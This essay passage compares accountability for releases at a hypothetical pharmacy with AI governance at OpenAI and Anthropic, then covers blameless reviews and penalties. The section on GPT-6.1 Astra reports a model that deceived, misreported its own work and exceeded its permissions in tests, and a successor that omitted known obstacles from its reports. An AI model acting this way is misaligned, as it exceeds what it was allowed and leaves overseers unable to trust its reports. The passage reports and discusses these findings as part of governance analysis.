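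OpenAI has also divided the work that supports these decisions. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that separate staff now own biological and cyber risk, and that no single team has a full view of the risks. Giving each risk an owner is an improvement on the pharmacy's pipeline, but a risk that falls between two subjects could still have no owner. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because of the model's cyber abilities, but according to The Next Web it has not said who made that decision.

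Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for deciding how to develop and release models. Under the version in force until February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The current version relies on published Risk Reports, which set out the dangers of the company's models and its reasons for going ahead.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes one case that requires other people's consent. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk already present across the industry, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Trust is a group of outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. In April, Anthropic amended the policy so that the Trust can request an external review of a report and must approve the reviewers (Anthropic,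 2026). The company has also expanded the channels for employees to report a possible breach.

The board and the Trust can therefore withhold an approval that the policy requires, which is more than OpenAI's advisory group can do. But the requirement applies to a special case, and Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, the company confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

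*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to exceed its permissions without checking back. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's account, adds that the model sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

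The decision required judgement as well as test scores. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up lazily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy but worse at staying within its limits, so somebody had to weigh the improvement against the decline.

It is unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it, but Rai and Reporter.gr attribute it to the company. Neither reports what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or whether anyone disagreed. The decision may not have gone through the procedure for catastrophic risks, because misreporting completed work is an alignment failure and OpenAI calls most of its risk tiers for loss of control "exploratory".

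The case still shows that a developer can decide not to release its own model, even at some cost. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI with a good decision but objects that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. He points out that users were promising to switch to Anthropic and that competitors might not show the same restraint. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

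On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). According to the safety report thezvi quotes, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was one of the two models more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work, and poor reporting was one reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1.

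GPT-6.2 may well be much more honest than the version OpenAI shelved, since that comparison is with GPT-6. But an outsider can't tell whether the new model met the old standard or OpenAI changed the standard. People could check if OpenAI published what the standard was and who judged that the model had met it.

### Blameless review and the incentive to check

When a bad release goes out anyway, the company has to find out why, often from people it might punish. In *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012), John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, wrote that engineers who expect punishment leave out details during an investigation. As a result, he wrote, managers know less about how the work really happens, so they fix the wrong things and the next failure becomes more likely.

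Etsy therefore asked engineers to give a full account of what they did, saw, expected and assumed, without fear of punishment. In a blameless review of the missing emails, the pharmacy would ask why approving the release made sense to the approver at the time. It would learn that all the checks had passed and 39 other releases were waiting, which are conditions it could change.

One objection to shielding approvers from all consequences is that someone who knew she would never face any might open fewer files at the end of a long day. Courts face the same objection when they allow easy excuses.

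Allspaw replies that engineers remain accountable because they have to explain the failure and help prevent another. Research on accountability offers some support for this, since people often judged better when they had to justify their process to well-informed people. But these explanations are required only after failures that somebody notices. An approver who catches nothing might go months without having to explain herself, unless her manager also asks about releases chosen at random.

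Some evidence suggests that fear affects what people report. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) expected better-led hospital nursing units to have fewer medication errors, but their recorded rates were higher. She concluded that nurses there were more willing to report mistakes. Her study covered only eight units and can't show how many errors the other units made. It does suggest that managers should be careful about rewarding low numbers of reported faults.

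In American aviation, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A company could similarly protect approvers who make honest mistakes and still discipline one who falsely claimed to have run a test.

Somebody then has to decide what counts as an honest mistake. The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues in *Just Culture* that who decides matters more than where the line is drawn. A manager who set the approver's workload has a reason to decide against her. Dekker also favours asking who was harmed, what they need and who is obliged to provide it. These questions include the patient, who may otherwise take "blameless" to mean that nobody will answer to her.

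The objection about incentives is weak when an approver has 12 minutes, because she could not have found most of what she misses. It is stronger when she has an hour, good evidence and the power to block a release. She then signs 40 harmful releases a year, and she could perhaps have caught some of them by trying harder. Asking her about those is much fairer than asking her about the 180 she signs when she has 12 minutes.

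### Removing the signature

For some releases, more time would not help because no one at the company can assess them. One response is to remove the approver's signature and make the organisation accountable instead, as the pharmacy does for its 32 low-risk releases.

The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price doubt that adding a person fixes an automated decision. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they observe that laws often require a person without saying what the person is for. The person might be there to correct errors, slow the process down or take responsibility, and a design that suits one purpose can defeat another. The scholars want the law to state the purpose and to regulate the people and machines together, and they accept that sometimes there should be no person in the loop.

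The pharmacy's original approver corrected a tenth of the harmful releases but could be blamed for the rest. If her real purpose was to take the blame, removing her signature would force the managers to record that nobody had assessed the release and explain why they thought it safe to go ahead.

Ben Green's proposal for government algorithms puts a similar burden on institutions. An agency would have to show that human oversight works, justify using the algorithm at all, and let the public review its case before going ahead. A private company can't hold a public review of each release, but it could justify the whole process once a year to its board or an outside auditor. Jackson goes further by demanding that governments assess AI models. This would create another approver, who would also need time, evidence and the power to make a binding refusal.

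If a company removes the approver's signature from low-risk releases, nobody catches the ten or so harmful ones that the approver would have found. The company also loses a person who might have noticed a problem that no test covers. A company could use the argument for removing the signature to drop a useful review simply because it is expensive, so it should have to show that the approver catches very little even with proper time and evidence.

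### When a company treats penalties as a cost

If only the organisation is held accountable, it may decide that paying for harm is cheaper than preventing it. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini report that when six Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled. The parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service. Companies may treat penalties the same way, since they are at least as used to comparing prices.

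Charging a pharmacy for the harm its releases cause can lead it to hire more approvers, if the charge is high enough. Suppose each harmful release costs patients £10,000 on average, and a second approver, who costs £80,000 a year, would review the next eight riskiest releases each day. If those included half of the 100 harmful releases that go out unsigned each year, and she caught 60% of them, she would stop 30 and prevent £300,000 of harm. A pharmacy that had to pay for all the harm it caused would therefore hire her.

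But many patients won't realise that a missing email made them ill, and others won't sue. If the pharmacy pays for only a tenth of the harm, hiring her costs £80,000 and saves it only £30,000 in compensation, so it is financially better off not hiring her and letting patients come to harm.

Economists usually recommend setting the payment at the harm divided by the chance that the company has to pay. If that chance is one in ten, the pharmacy would have to pay £100,000 for each £10,000 of harm that comes to light. Compensation normally covers only the claimant's loss, so the other £90,000 would have to come from a regulator's fine, and a regulator rarely knows how much harm went unnoticed. Requiring the pharmacy to look for affected patients and report what it finds would make it more likely to have to pay for the harm it causes.

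Penalties that the company can't simply pay would also help. A regulator could stop the pharmacy's automatic releases until the pharmacy showed that it had improved the process. The regulator could also hold a senior manager to a personal duty of reasonable care over that process, as British banking rules do. An individual would again be accountable, but that person would be able to hire the second approver.
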